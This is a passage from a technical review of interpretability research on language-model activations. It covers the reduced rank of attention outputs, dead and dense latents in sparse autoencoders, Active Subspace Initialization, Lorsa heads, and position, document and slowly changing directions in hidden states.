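| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Directions that recover 99% of the loss | 39.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

For the last row, they kept only the strongest directions and measured how much of the increase in loss from zeroing the activations this avoided. Attention outputs need about 1,600 directions and the other two types about 3,900, even though the test is probably stricter for attention outputs. Zeroing the residual stream wipes out everything the model has computed so far, whereas zeroing one layer's attention output leaves most of the computation intact, so one percent of the increase is a much smaller amount of loss for attention outputs.

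The first version of the paper, from August 2025, relied on the 99% variance count, but the February 2026 revision reports effective rank instead. The two measures can differ. In the first section, both directions of the four-token matrix are needed to reach 99% of the variance, but its effective rank is 1.65. Here the measures nearly agree. In layer 15, the effective rank is 2,506 (61% of 4,096) for the attention output and 3,611 (88%) for the residual stream.

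Wang and colleagues found the same pattern at variance thresholds from 50% to 99.99%, in other layers, in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B, and on Chinese text and code. The exceptions were Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3-8B on GitHub code, where the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output. A few very strong directions in the residual stream could cause this, even if every direction is in use.

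All these figures pool tokens from many documents, so the weak directions are weak across the whole collection. This is a stronger result than finding a reduced rank within each document separately, because pooling tends to raise the rank.

### The output matrix and overlapping heads

Each of the 32 heads in a Llama attention layer produces 128 numbers per token. Concatenating them gives a row of 4,096 numbers, and stacking these rows gives a matrix *Z* (here the head outputs, not the sparse codes of earlier sections). The output matrix $W_O$ then maps the head outputs into the residual stream, $O = ZW_O$. For any direction *e* of unit length, Wang and colleagues split the variance of the output into two factors:

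$$\text{Var}(Oe) = \text{Var}(ZW_Oe) = \|v\|^2\,\text{Var}(Z\hat{v}), \qquad v = W_O e,\quad \hat{v} = v/\|v\|.$$

The factor $\|v\|^2$ measures how strongly the output matrix writes along *e*. The other factor measures how much the head outputs vary in the corresponding direction.

Suppose there are only two heads, each with a single number, and a residual stream of two dimensions:

$$W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

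The first head writes along (1, 0) and the second along (0.8, 0.6). If the two heads' values vary independently with variance 1, the head outputs vary equally in every direction, so $\text{Var}(Z\hat{v})$ is 1 for every *e*. But $\|v\|^2$ is 1.8 when *e* points halfway between the two heads' directions and 0.2 when *e* is perpendicular to that. The halfway direction therefore holds 90% of the output's variance, purely because the heads write in similar directions. This lowers the effective rank from 2 to about 1.75.

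In Llama, the variance of *O* follows the variance of *Z* along the strongest directions. Along the weakest directions, the variance of *O* drops mainly because $\|v\|^2$ drops. The output matrix therefore explains why *O* has almost no variance in so many directions, but not the high variance in the few strongest ones.

The 32 heads write into subspaces of 128 dimensions each, which fill the 4,096 dimensions only if they do not overlap. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* attributes the reduced rank to overlap between these subspaces. The factorisation alone cannot establish this, because the output matrix would also have weak directions if each head wrote only weakly along some of its own 128 dimensions.

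Separate evidence suggests that heads share directions. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained sparse dictionary models to predict what an attention layer does in an 18-layer transformer. When they tied each feature to a single head instead of letting it draw on several, the models needed two to four times as many active features for the same error. They describe the work as preliminary and studied a different model, but the result is what one would expect if several heads often write the same feature.

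### Low rank in a weak sense

"Reduced rank" describes a matrix with an effective rank of 2,506 better than "low-rank", which suits matrices like the background of a surveillance video. For a matrix of 10 million rows and 4,096 columns, the PCP recovery theorem would guarantee recovery only up to a rank of about 16, even if the constants $\rho_r$ and μ were both 1.

Attention outputs also differ from the sum of a low-rank part and a sparse part, a model in which the dictionary should overlap as little as possible with the low-rank subspace. Their dictionary lies almost entirely inside the active subspace. Wang and colleagues compared the living latents of two SAEs with the directions outside this subspace and found no cosine above 0.15. The same activations are thus both reduced in rank and sparsely codable, with no separate low-rank component to remove. Wang and colleagues suggest that the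 directions outside the active subspace either carry too little signal for an SAE to learn from or contain only small parts of features that lie mostly elsewhere.

### Dead latents in attention-output SAEs

Llama Scope is an open collection of SAEs for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, each with 32,768 latents. Wang and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never activated over 10 million tokens. They found the most dead latents in the SAEs for the attention outputs of all layers and the MLP outputs of the last two layers. These activations also have the lowest intrinsic dimension. The MLP results suggest that the problem is not specific to attention.

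Wang and colleagues then trained their own SAEs at three sparsity budgets. The table shows the share of dead latents in a dictionary of 32,768.

| Activations | Effective rank | *k* = 32 | *k* = 64 | *k* = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
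| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The proposed explanation is that randomly initialised latents don't match the geometry of the activations. At the start of training, a latent's coefficient in a TopK SAE is the dot product of its random direction with the activation. If the direction lies mostly where the activations barely vary, the coefficient stays small and the latent rarely makes the top *k*. A latent that is never selected gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so its direction doesn't improve.

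### Active Subspace Initialization

Active Subspace Initialization (ASI) changes only the starting point of training:

1. Take a batch of activations and subtract their average.
2. Compute the SVD and keep the strongest $d_{\text{init}}$ directions, the columns of a matrix *V*.
3. Draw random dictionary directions and project them onto these, replacing the dictionary *D* with $DVV^\top$.
4. Set the encoder to the transpose of the dictionary.

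Training then proceeds as usual, and the latents can leave the subspace. Wang and colleagues used 768 directions in their largest experiments and found that anything from 256 to 2,048 worked. A random subspace of the same size made every measure worse, so the benefit comes from choosing high-variance directions, not from starting in a smaller space.

With 32,768 latents and *k* = 50 on the layer 15 attention output, the averages over three training runs were:

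| Method | Dead latents | Normalised squared error | Added language model loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 16,144 | 0.334 | 0.0084 |
| TopK with auxiliary loss | 55 | 0.322 | 0.0080 |
| TopK with ASI | 4 | 0.317 | 0.0078 |

ASI revives almost half of the dictionary's latents but reduces the error by only 5%. Its advantage over the auxiliary loss is under 2%, though it persisted in a test with 15 runs per method. In layer 7, ASI had a lower error than the auxiliary loss (0.289 against 0.298) even though it left 5,308 latents dead and the auxiliary loss left only 98, so fewer dead latents do not always mean a better dictionary. The latents that the auxiliary loss keeps alive apparently contribute little.

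In a dictionary of a million latents, Wang and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1% by combining ASI with a different optimiser, SparseAdam. At that size, ASI alone reconstructs better than the auxiliary loss but leaves more latents dead. The standard optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients for every parameter. If a latent has been inactive for a long time, these averages are out of date, and when it next activates they can cause a disproportionately large update that may leave it permanently inactive. SparseAdam updates a latent's parameters and averages only when that latent has a non-zero gradient. Combining it with ASI also gave the lowest error at large sizes.

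ASI has little effect if training begins with very many active latents and gradually reduces their number, a common schedule for JumpReLU SAEs. The latents then drift out of the active subspace before the sparsity constraint tightens. For such schedules, Wang and colleagues recommend training first on PCA-reduced activations and returning to the full space later.

ASI increases the number of usable latents, but it does not appear to make individual latents easier to understand. In a blind rating of 50 latents from each SAE, 31 from the SAE trained with ASI and 30 from the ordinary TopK SAE showed a clear pattern with at most two exceptions.

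### Rank as a cause

Wang and colleagues call low rank a root cause of dead latents in some places, but they concede in their discussion that the causal mechanism remains unclear. Their results give reasons to doubt that low rank is the cause. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet at *k* = 32, 45.7% of latents are dead in layer 15 and 0.3% in layer 23. Among attention outputs, layer 15 has a lower rank than layer 23 but fewer dead latents at *k* = 64 and *k* = 128. Raising *k* from 32 to 128 cuts the dead share for layer 15's attention outputs from 80% to 26% without any change in the activations. Rank clearly separates attention outputs from residual streams, but it is a much weaker predictor of dead latents within either group.

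The ASI experiments are better evidence of cause, since they change only the initialisation. They show that starting directions matter, but not that the 40% of nearly unused directions cause latents to die. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has, on average, 61% of its squared length inside a subspace of 2,506 dimensions, so a random latent lies mostly within the active subspace. For a subspace of 768 dimensions, the share is only 19%. Since ASI works with 768 directions, and even with 256, the important property may be how much of the variance the strongest few hundred directions hold.

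This would change the role of the output matrix, which mainly accounts for the weak end of the spectrum. One could test it by training SAEs on the head outputs *Z* and the attention outputs *O* of the same layer. If compression by $W_O$ causes the dead latents, the SAEs for *Z* should have far fewer of them. Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, already uses *Z*, but it also differs from Llama Scope in model and training, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of using *Z*. One could also rescale the attention outputs so that all directions have equal variance, and count the dead latents again.

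### Low-rank sparse attention

SAEs on attention outputs have been useful for studying heads. Kissane, in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, used them to investigate why models have so many seemingly redundant induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The SAEs suggested that some of these heads match long prefixes and others match short ones, and further analysis confirmed this. However, such an SAE describes only the information that arrives at a token, not where it came from.

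He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, therefore replace the attention layer itself. Their low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, receives the same input as the original layer and learns to predict its output. A Lorsa head *h* reads a single number from each token $x_j$ and adds these numbers up using its attention weights $A^h_{ij}$. The layer then keeps the *K* heads with the largest totals at position *i*:

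$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\,(x_j \cdot w_v^h), \qquad \hat{o}_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h.$$

In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the original 32 attention heads, and 128 of the Lorsa heads are active per token. The total $z_i^h$ corresponds to a latent's coefficient in an SAE, and $w_o^h$ to its dictionary direction. Unlike an SAE coefficient, $z_i^h$ is a sum over *j*, so it can be separated into the contributions of each earlier token.

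"Low-rank" here describes the weights. The matrix that carries information from one token to another through a Lorsa head has rank 1, whereas in an original Llama head it can have rank 128. Using rank-1 heads doesn't limit the rank of the activation matrix, because their 32,000 output directions can together span all 4,096 dimensions. The outputs of an ordinary attention layer can also have reduced rank even though none of its heads is as simple as a Lorsa head.

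The two findings are connected by the problem of dead units. He and colleagues reported that most heads in Lorsa, like most latents in their attention SAEs, stayed inactive despite a search for better training settings. They wondered whether the space of attention outputs was structured differently from that of other activations. Wang and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, then applied a version of ASI to Lorsa, initializing each group of Lorsa heads in the active subspace of one original head. This substantially reduced the number of dead heads and improved reconstruction.

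Some Lorsa heads have very specific functions. For the prompt "36+62=", three heads together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and only 36 fits all three. Other heads carry a topic such as the presidency from a keyword to all later tokens of a sentence, which could be one source of slowly changing directions in the residual stream. In automated tests on the small model Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads were easier to interpret than SAE latents in 6 of 24 comparisons and harder in 3, with no clear difference in the other 15.

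He and colleagues also traced Lorsa heads in Pythia-160M to the original heads. About half came mainly from a single original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. This again fits the idea that the original heads' outputs overlap.

Lorsa does not simplify queries and keys, which determine which positions a head attends to. They keep their full dimension because performance dropped sharply when He and colleagues made it smaller than in the original heads. To save parameters, each group of 128 Lorsa heads in Llama shares one set of queries and keys, so the heads are not fully independent.

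It is also doubtful that one dimension is the right size for what a head transports. Jermyn and colleagues grouped their attention features by which original heads they used and found that the group sizes followed a smooth power law. They had expected many small groups for simple associations and a few large ones for copying. If attention has no typical number of dimensions, some Lorsa heads are probably parts of operations that span several dimensions. That would fit the observation by He and colleagues that heads with shared queries and keys often have related functions.

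Later work examines queries and keys more directly. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features at the query and key positions. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* similarly analyzes Lorsa heads in Qwen3-1.7B, listing the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to a head's attention from one position to another.

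## Position, document and slowly changing directions in hidden states

Part of a token's activation depends on its position and the kind of text it appears in, rather than on the token itself. Position advances the same way in every text, while topic and style often stay the same for hundreds of tokens. Position and text type are both natural candidates for the low-rank component *L*, although they are low-rank in different senses.

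### Global mean, position, document and remainder

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separate the two by averaging. Take *C* texts of *T* tokens each and write $h_{c,t}$ for the activation at position *t* of text *c*, all at one layer. Then

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}.$$

The global mean μ is the average hidden state over all tokens. The position part $\text{pos}_t$ is the average over all texts at position *t*, minus μ. The document part $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average over all positions of text *c*, minus μ. The remainder is the hidden state minus these three parts. A two-way analysis of variance uses the same arithmetic.

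Here are two invented documents of three tokens, with activations in two dimensions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Document average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | (2, 9) | (4, 7) | (6, 8) | (4, 8) |
| Document B | (2, 1) | (4, 3) | (6, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Position average | (2, 5) | (4, 5) | (6, 5) | (4, 5) |

The global mean is (4, 5). The position parts are (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the document parts are (0, 3) for A and (0, −3) for B. The first token of document A is therefore

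$$(2, 9) = (4, 5) + (-2, 0) + (0, 3) + (0, 1),$$

with a remainder of (0, 1).

The position and document parts in this table are perpendicular, but averaging does not guarantee this. If activations had only one dimension, the same formulas would apply and both parts would lie on the same line. Averaging does not guarantee a low rank either, because 512 position vectors that sum to zero can span up to 511 directions.

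### What Song and Zhong measured

Song and Zhong applied the decomposition to GPT-2, BERT (which predicts masked words instead of the next one), BLOOM-560M and Llama-2-7B, using 6,400 excerpts of up to 512 tokens. They dropped the first token of each excerpt because it attracts a large share of the attention and distorts the results. The table gives their results for web text, averaged over layers.

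| Model | Rank of position part | Relative size of position part | Cosine within a document | Cosine between documents | Cosine of position with document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| BERT | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM-560M | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The rank is the number of singular values that stand out from noise. About ten directions out of a possible 511 is low rank in the strict sense, unlike the 2,506 directions in Llama's attention outputs.

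The relative size of the position part is its largest singular value divided by that of the centred activations, so it compares their strongest directions and is not a share of the total variance. In GPT-2 this ratio stays above 0.97 up to layer 8, falls to 0.48 in layer 11 and is 0.08 after the last layer, where position information is no longer needed.

The Llama figures may partly reflect a few outlier tokens with nearly constant activations. From layer 1 to layer 11, the relative size hardly changes (0.146 to 0.154), and almost all of the position part's squared size lies along a single direction. Outlier tokens would produce this pattern if they tended to occur early in a text, and dropping the first token may not have removed all of them.

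The position part forms a smooth curve, often a spiral, when plotted along its two strongest directions. Song and Zhong prove that smoothness explains the low rank. If the table of cosine similarities between all pairs of positions varies smoothly, a few low-frequency cosine waves reproduce it closely, and the error bound shrinks as a power of the number of waves. In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies account for 99.7% of the table.

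The smooth curve seems to come from training on ordinary text. It persists, with a rank of about 10, when BLOOM reads random tokens. But in a small transformer that Song and Zhong trained only on addition problems, the ten lowest frequencies account for only about half of the table. GPT-2 also does not simply carry its input position vectors forward through the residual stream. Its activations grow more than a hundredfold across the layers, and those at layer 0 are almost perpendicular to those at layer 1.

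When Song and Zhong took 32 excerpts from each of four documents, the document parts of the hidden states formed four clusters that matched the documents. This alone does not show that the model represents a topic, because excerpts from one document also share much of their vocabulary, which affects any average over their tokens.

For GPT-2 and BERT, the cosines between position and document vectors are below the random baseline of about 0.1 that Song and Zhong report. For BLOOM and Llama 2 they are above it, reaching 0.32 for Llama 2 on Wikipedia text. "Nearly orthogonal" is therefore a fair description of these vectors in GPT-2 and BERT, but a less accurate one in Llama 2.

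The angle between the position part of an activation and the rest of it matters because attention compares pairs of activations. When each activation is written as the sum of these two parts, the comparison splits into four terms, which Song and Zhong computed separately. In GPT-2, the position–position term explains why some heads attend to neighbouring tokens, and the term without position explains why others attend to earlier copies of the same token. If the two parts pointed in similar directions, it would be harder for a head to use one without the other.

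Song and Zhong acknowledge that the remainder is not negligible, and it contains the information specific to each token. In the equation *X* = *L* + *ZD* + *E*, one would look for the sparse part, *ZD*, in this remainder. The position part contributes to the hidden state of almost every token, and some dense latents track it.

### Position in newer models

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) used the same averages in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, on several versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and on Llama-3-8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens have distinct position vectors. In TinyLlama, later tokens acquire distinct vectors over the next few layers.

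To test which position information the model uses, Dong and colleagues edited the value vectors, which carry information from one token to later ones. In Llama-3-8B, removing the position part from the first few tokens raised perplexity from 6.7 to more than 1,000, while removing it from tokens 32 to 256 left perplexity at 6.6. This looks like strong evidence that the first tokens anchor the position of all the others.

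However, removing the global mean along with the position part of the first few tokens did less damage, raising perplexity to only 17.2. Much of the harm in the first test therefore probably came from leaving an average value vector at places that later tokens attend to heavily, rather than from the loss of position information. The test also concerns the very start of the text, part of which Song and Zhong excluded.

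Most newer language models, including Llama 2 and 3, use rotary position encoding. Each attention layer rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so position affects the comparison between them only through the distance between the tokens. Because this method adds no position vector to the residual stream, position has to enter the stream through attention. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) finds the same in rotary image models.

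Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how much absolute position still matters to attention once the distance between two tokens is known. In Llama-3.2-3B, absolute position explains an additional 30% of the variance for the first five tokens and less than 2% beyond the 25th. Part of the effect arises because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so early tokens have fewer tokens to attend to. The rest comes from the residual stream.

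Ruscio and colleagues then projected out the single direction that best predicts position in Llama-3.2-1B. The effect fell by only 3%, so they conclude that position information in the residual stream is spread over many directions. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they estimate that the residual stream accounts for only 18% of the effect in this model, and removing one direction therefore achieved about a sixth of the largest possible reduction. A ten-dimensional position component would also survive the loss of one dimension. Removing the ten strongest directions of the position averages would be a better test.

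In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) removed two position directions at every layer and measured the damage to the model's induction ability. For GPT-2 models, Wang took the directions from the input position vectors. Removing them reduced induction ability by 31% in GPT-2 Small but only 2% in the medium and large versions, which apparently use weaker position directions or none. For the rotary Pythia models, Wang estimated the directions by averaging middle-layer activations over sequences of random tokens. Removing these reduced induction ability by 88% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 68% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

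The Pythia results are weak evidence about position specifically, since the same removal raised the loss on ordinary text by 6.5 and 9.3 nats. A model with a loss that high can hardly predict text. The removed directions are certainly important, because removing two random ones had almost no effect, but they may carry information about much more than position.

### Searching for directions that change slowly

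Averaging by position and by document finds only structure that follows those two labels. A 2026 pilot study instead looked for any direction along which activations change slowly. It used the 2,304-dimensional residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 5,000 web documents from the C4 dataset, each 1,024 tokens long.

The study measures a direction's timescale as follows:

1. Project every token's activation onto the direction, which gives one number per token.
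2. Subtract the document's own average from these numbers.
3. Compute the autocorrelation, the correlation between values *k* tokens apart, for each *k*, and average it over documents.
4. Take the first *k* at which the smoothed result falls below a fixed threshold.

Suppose the values in an eight-token document are 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1. The average product of neighbouring values is 5/7, or 0.71, and at a distance of two tokens it is 0.33. If the values alternate between 1 and −1, the average product for neighbours is −1. A document in which every value is 3 contributes nothing, because subtracting the document's average leaves only zeros. The timescale therefore measures slow change within a document and excludes anything that is constant throughout it. Song and Zhong's document part captures that constant component.

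To find slow directions, the study maximises

$$\frac{w^\top C_{\text{lag}}\, w}{w^\top C_0\, w},$$

where $C_0$ is the covariance of activations at the same token and $C_{\text{lag}}$ combines the covariances between activations several tokens apart. The denominator prevents the method from simply choosing directions with high variance. Neuroscientists have long used a similar method, slow feature analysis.

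The study compared 256 directions fitted this way with 256 principal components and 512 random directions. The 90th percentile of the timescale was 17 tokens for the fitted directions and one token for each of the other two groups. About 31 of the fitted directions accounted for roughly 80% of the total excess timescale, where a direction's excess is its timescale minus the median timescale of the random directions.

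These 31 directions are nearly perpendicular to each other, but some are much slower than others. Random mixtures of all 31 had a median timescale of 25 tokens, compared with 116 for mixtures of the slowest five and 492 for the slowest direction alone. The number 31 depends on the 80% cut-off, and a stricter count would be closer to five.

Shuffling the tokens within each document reduced the 90th percentile from 17 tokens to 1. A document's overall vocabulary therefore cannot explain the persistence, since shuffling leaves it unchanged. Two simpler explanations remain. One is that related words tend to occur close together, and shuffling scatters them. The other is a smooth position curve, which would also count as slow and disappear after shuffling. Shuffling whole sentences instead would help test the first explanation, and subtracting the position averages before the fit would remove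 the second.

### Slow directions and principal components

The strongest principal components only partly capture the slow directions, and individual principal components change quickly. The top 31 components contain only 9% of the squared length of the 31 slow directions, and the top 256 contain 52%. Yet removing the top principal components almost completely eliminated the persistence of slow directions fitted on separate documents, as did removing an equal number of slow directions. Removing 256 random directions had hardly any effect.

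A slow signal can be almost undetectable in each principal component and still be fully recoverable from a combination of them. Suppose the signal *s* has variance 1 and is spread evenly over 100 components, each also with variance 1. Each component then contains *s*/10, which is 1% of its variance, and the rest changes quickly. If the autocorrelation of *s* after 20 tokens is 0.8, the autocorrelation of each component is only 0.008, too small for the component to count as slow. But the direction that weights all 100 components equally recovers *s* in full. Correlations between different components at different tokens account for 99% of the autocorrelation in that direction, and PCA cannot detect them because it uses only correlations within the same token.

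This also explains how removing principal components can destroy persistence even when none of them is slow. The study fixed its test directions before the removal and did not search again afterwards, so a different combination of the remaining directions could still be slow. Repeating the fit on the reduced activations would show whether such a combination exists.

After a correction for expected overlap, the slow directions also overlap with the space of attention outputs more than principal components do. This is consistent with attention carrying lasting information through a text, as the topic heads in Lorsa seem to do, but it does not show that attention maintains these directions.

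### What the slow directions track

To find out what the directions encode, the study looked for runs of at least eight tokens with values in the top 5%. A typical direction from the slow subspace had such runs in 126 of 500 documents, compared with 18 for a typical direction from the top 31 principal components. The texts in these runs mostly shared a register, subject area, type of formatting or source template. Examples include legal and privacy boilerplate and leftovers from web scraping.

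These labels are coarse summaries of a small number of examples. They suggest that the directions stay steady throughout a passage and change when the kind of text changes. The study found no evidence that the directions hold variables the model updates as it reasons, such as a running count or an intermediate conclusion. C4 would probably not reveal such variables even if they existed, and a corpus of proofs or long programs would be a better place to look for them.

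*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also suggests that slow structure reflects what a text is about. In the same model, slowly changing features separate five exam subjects more clearly than the original activations do, although they were trained without subject labels. The pilot itself covers one model, one layer and one corpus, so it is unclear whether other models have a slow subspace of similar size. The particular directions probably depend on the corpus.

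### Low rank within a document and over a corpus

The position part and the document part behave very differently when one pools documents. Let *P* be the matrix with rows $\text{pos}_1, \dots, \text{pos}_T$ and let **1** be a column of *T* ones. For *N* documents, the two parts of the activation matrix are

$$L_{\text{pos}} = \begin{pmatrix} P\\ P\\ \vdots\\ P \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L_{\text{doc}} = \begin{pmatrix} \mathbf{1}\,\text{ctx}_1^\top\\ \mathbf{1}\,\text{ctx}_2^\top\\ \vdots\\ \mathbf{1}\,\text{ctx}_N^\top \end{pmatrix}.$$

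The position part repeats the same block for every document, so its rank stays at about 10 however many documents are stacked. The document part behaves like the topic directions in the first section. Each block has rank 1, but the rank of the whole stack is the number of linearly independent document vectors. For *N* documents, this can be as high as *N*, or *N* − 1 after subtracting the global mean, but it can't exceed the dimension of the space.

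Suppose 100 documents have the same number of tokens, and their document vectors are perpendicular and have the same norm. The document part then has 100 equal singular values, so its effective rank is 100. A fixed 24-dimensional subspace can capture at most 24% of the document part's squared size. A structure can therefore be low-rank within every text but not across the corpus.

In GPT-2, the vectors for excerpts from the same real document have an average cosine of 0.44. If each excerpt's vector is the sum of a shared document vector and a perpendicular part of its own, the shared vector accounts for 44% of the squared length. The rest is specific to the excerpt, although some of it is probably noise from averaging over a limited number of tokens. The document part may therefore drift within a single long document and need more than one direction to describe it.

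The pilot's slow directions remained slow on documents outside the training set, so at least some slow structure is low-rank across C4. This is plausible for register and formatting, which recur on many web pages. But the method could hardly have found directions that are slow in only one document, because it pools thousands of documents and such directions have a short timescale on average. The 31 directions therefore can't be used to estimate how much slow structure is specific to individual documents.

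Pooling can change whether such structure belongs in the low-rank or the sparse part of the model. In the earlier example with a known dictionary and λ = 0.003, the objective placed a direction in *L* only if it appeared on more than about 100,000 of a million tokens. The constant vector of a 1,000-token document is low-rank within that document, but it appears on only 1,000 of the million tokens. The objective would therefore put it in the sparse code, as a latent that is active throughout that document and nowhere else.

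An SAE has too few latents to give every document its own, and a fixed low-rank component cannot cover every document's constant vector. Estimating this vector from the document itself avoids both limits. The average hidden state over the tokens so far approaches the document's vector, whatever its direction, provided that position and token-specific content average out. The estimate has to adapt as the text continues, because new passages can introduce new directions.

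## Dense latents in sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2

SAE training penalizes every active latent, yet some latents in trained SAEs are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. These dense latents may represent a low-rank component of the activations, since a standard SAE has almost no other way to represent one. They could also be a side effect of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) examined both explanations, mainly on the Gemma Scope SAEs for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, which have about 16,000 latents per layer.

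The figures reported for the last layer imply somewhat more than 100 dense latents. These latents make up less than 1% of the dictionary, but each is active on at least 10% of tokens, so on average at least ten of them are active per token.

### Training artefact or signal in the model

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, explain how training alone could produce dense latents. The usual penalty counts active latents, and the average count per token is the sum of all latents' firing frequencies. Ten latents that each fire on 10% of tokens therefore incur the same penalty as one that fires on 91% and nine that each fire on 1%. The penalty doesn't discourage the second arrangement, so it will appear whenever it reduces the reconstruction error.

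Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. The squares sum to 0.10 in the first arrangement and 0.83 in the second, so the new term penalises the second far more. In dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, it removed nearly all dense latents and made reconstruction modestly worse. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses a related penalty in its SAEs for the newer Gemma 3 models, so those SAEs are poorly suited to studying dense latents.

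Smith and colleagues warn that the penalty used to remove dense latents may simply split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. The dense signal would then still be in the dictionary but harder to see, so the fact that removal does little harm would not show that dense latents carry little information.

Some dense latents depend on the training settings. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that SAEs for GPT-2 Small develop many of them once *k*, the number of latents active on each token, reaches 256, and especially at 512. Since 256 is already a third of the model's 768 dimensions, an SAE can do about as well by learning the strongest directions and using them on every token as by using a sparse code. The same fraction of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would be 768 active latents, more than ten times the typical number, so this cannot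 be the main explanation for Gemma's dense latents.

Sun and colleagues changed the activations instead of the penalty:

1. Take an SAE for layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and find the subspace that its dense latents span.
2. Set the component of every activation in this subspace to zero, and train a new SAE on the result.
3. As a control, do the same with the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents.

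The new SAE developed virtually no dense latents, while the control SAE still had many. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. This suggests that the training objective alone does not create dense latents, since it should then have produced them again in other directions. Longer training does not remove them, as their number stabilizes within the first 100,000 steps.

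This is good evidence that dense latents depend on particular directions in the activations, but weaker evidence that the model represents something dense along each of them. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Twenty unrelated features that each appear on 1% of tokens and overlap with the same direction could produce a latent that fires on almost 20% of tokens, and removing the direction would eliminate this latent too. The control also matches the number of latents but not the variance they account for, which is probably much larger for the dense ones. An SAE that built dense latents from whichever directions were strongest might therefore produce the same result. A stricter control would remove an equal amount of variance in other directions. Repeating the experiment in a middle layer would also help, because the last two layers have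 unusually many dense latents.

An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that SAEs trained from different random initialisations learned the same subspace for the dense latents but different individual latents within it. This fits a low-rank component particularly well, because the axes within a low-rank subspace are arbitrary and the sparsity penalty does little to determine them when latents are active together much of the time. A single dense latent may therefore mix several signals, even if the subspace is meaningful.

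### Antipodal pairs and the sparsity budget

Most dense latents come in antipodal pairs, two latents that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score. For latent *i*, with encoder direction $e_i$ and dictionary direction $d_i$, it is

$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j).$$

If the encoder directions of two latents have a cosine of −0.95 and their dictionary directions a cosine of −0.98, their score is the product, 0.93. Two near-copies of a latent would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues checked for them and found none. Most dense latents, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens, score above 0.9. The same pattern appears in GPT-2 Small and in TopK SAEs. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the two members of a pair are never active on the same token.

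The latents form opposed pairs because their coefficients cannot be negative. If the activations vary freely in a plane, an SAE can cover the plane with the four directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The vector (3, −2) is then 3 times the first direction plus 2 times the fourth. In general, a subspace of *r* dimensions uses up to 2*r* latents in opposed pairs, and about *r* of them are active on each token.

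Fewer than two latents per axis would be enough in principle. Three directions at 120° to each other can cover a plane, but the correct coefficient for one of them depends on which of its neighbours is active, and a one-layer encoder cannot compute that. A single latent could cover a whole axis if it stayed active on every token and the decoder bias subtracted a constant. With a pair, both latents can switch off when the value is close to zero, which leaves one fewer latent active.

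A dense subspace therefore takes up a much larger share of the sparsity budget than of the dictionary. With *r* = 10, roughly the rank of the position part that Song and Zhong measured, the pairs occupy 20 of 16,384 latents, or 0.1% of the dictionary. With a budget of 50 active latents per token, they use about ten on every token, or 20% of the budget. If all of the dense latents in Gemma's last layer were paired, they would span 50 to 60 dimensions, which is a small part of the 2,304 available but large compared with most sparsity budgets.

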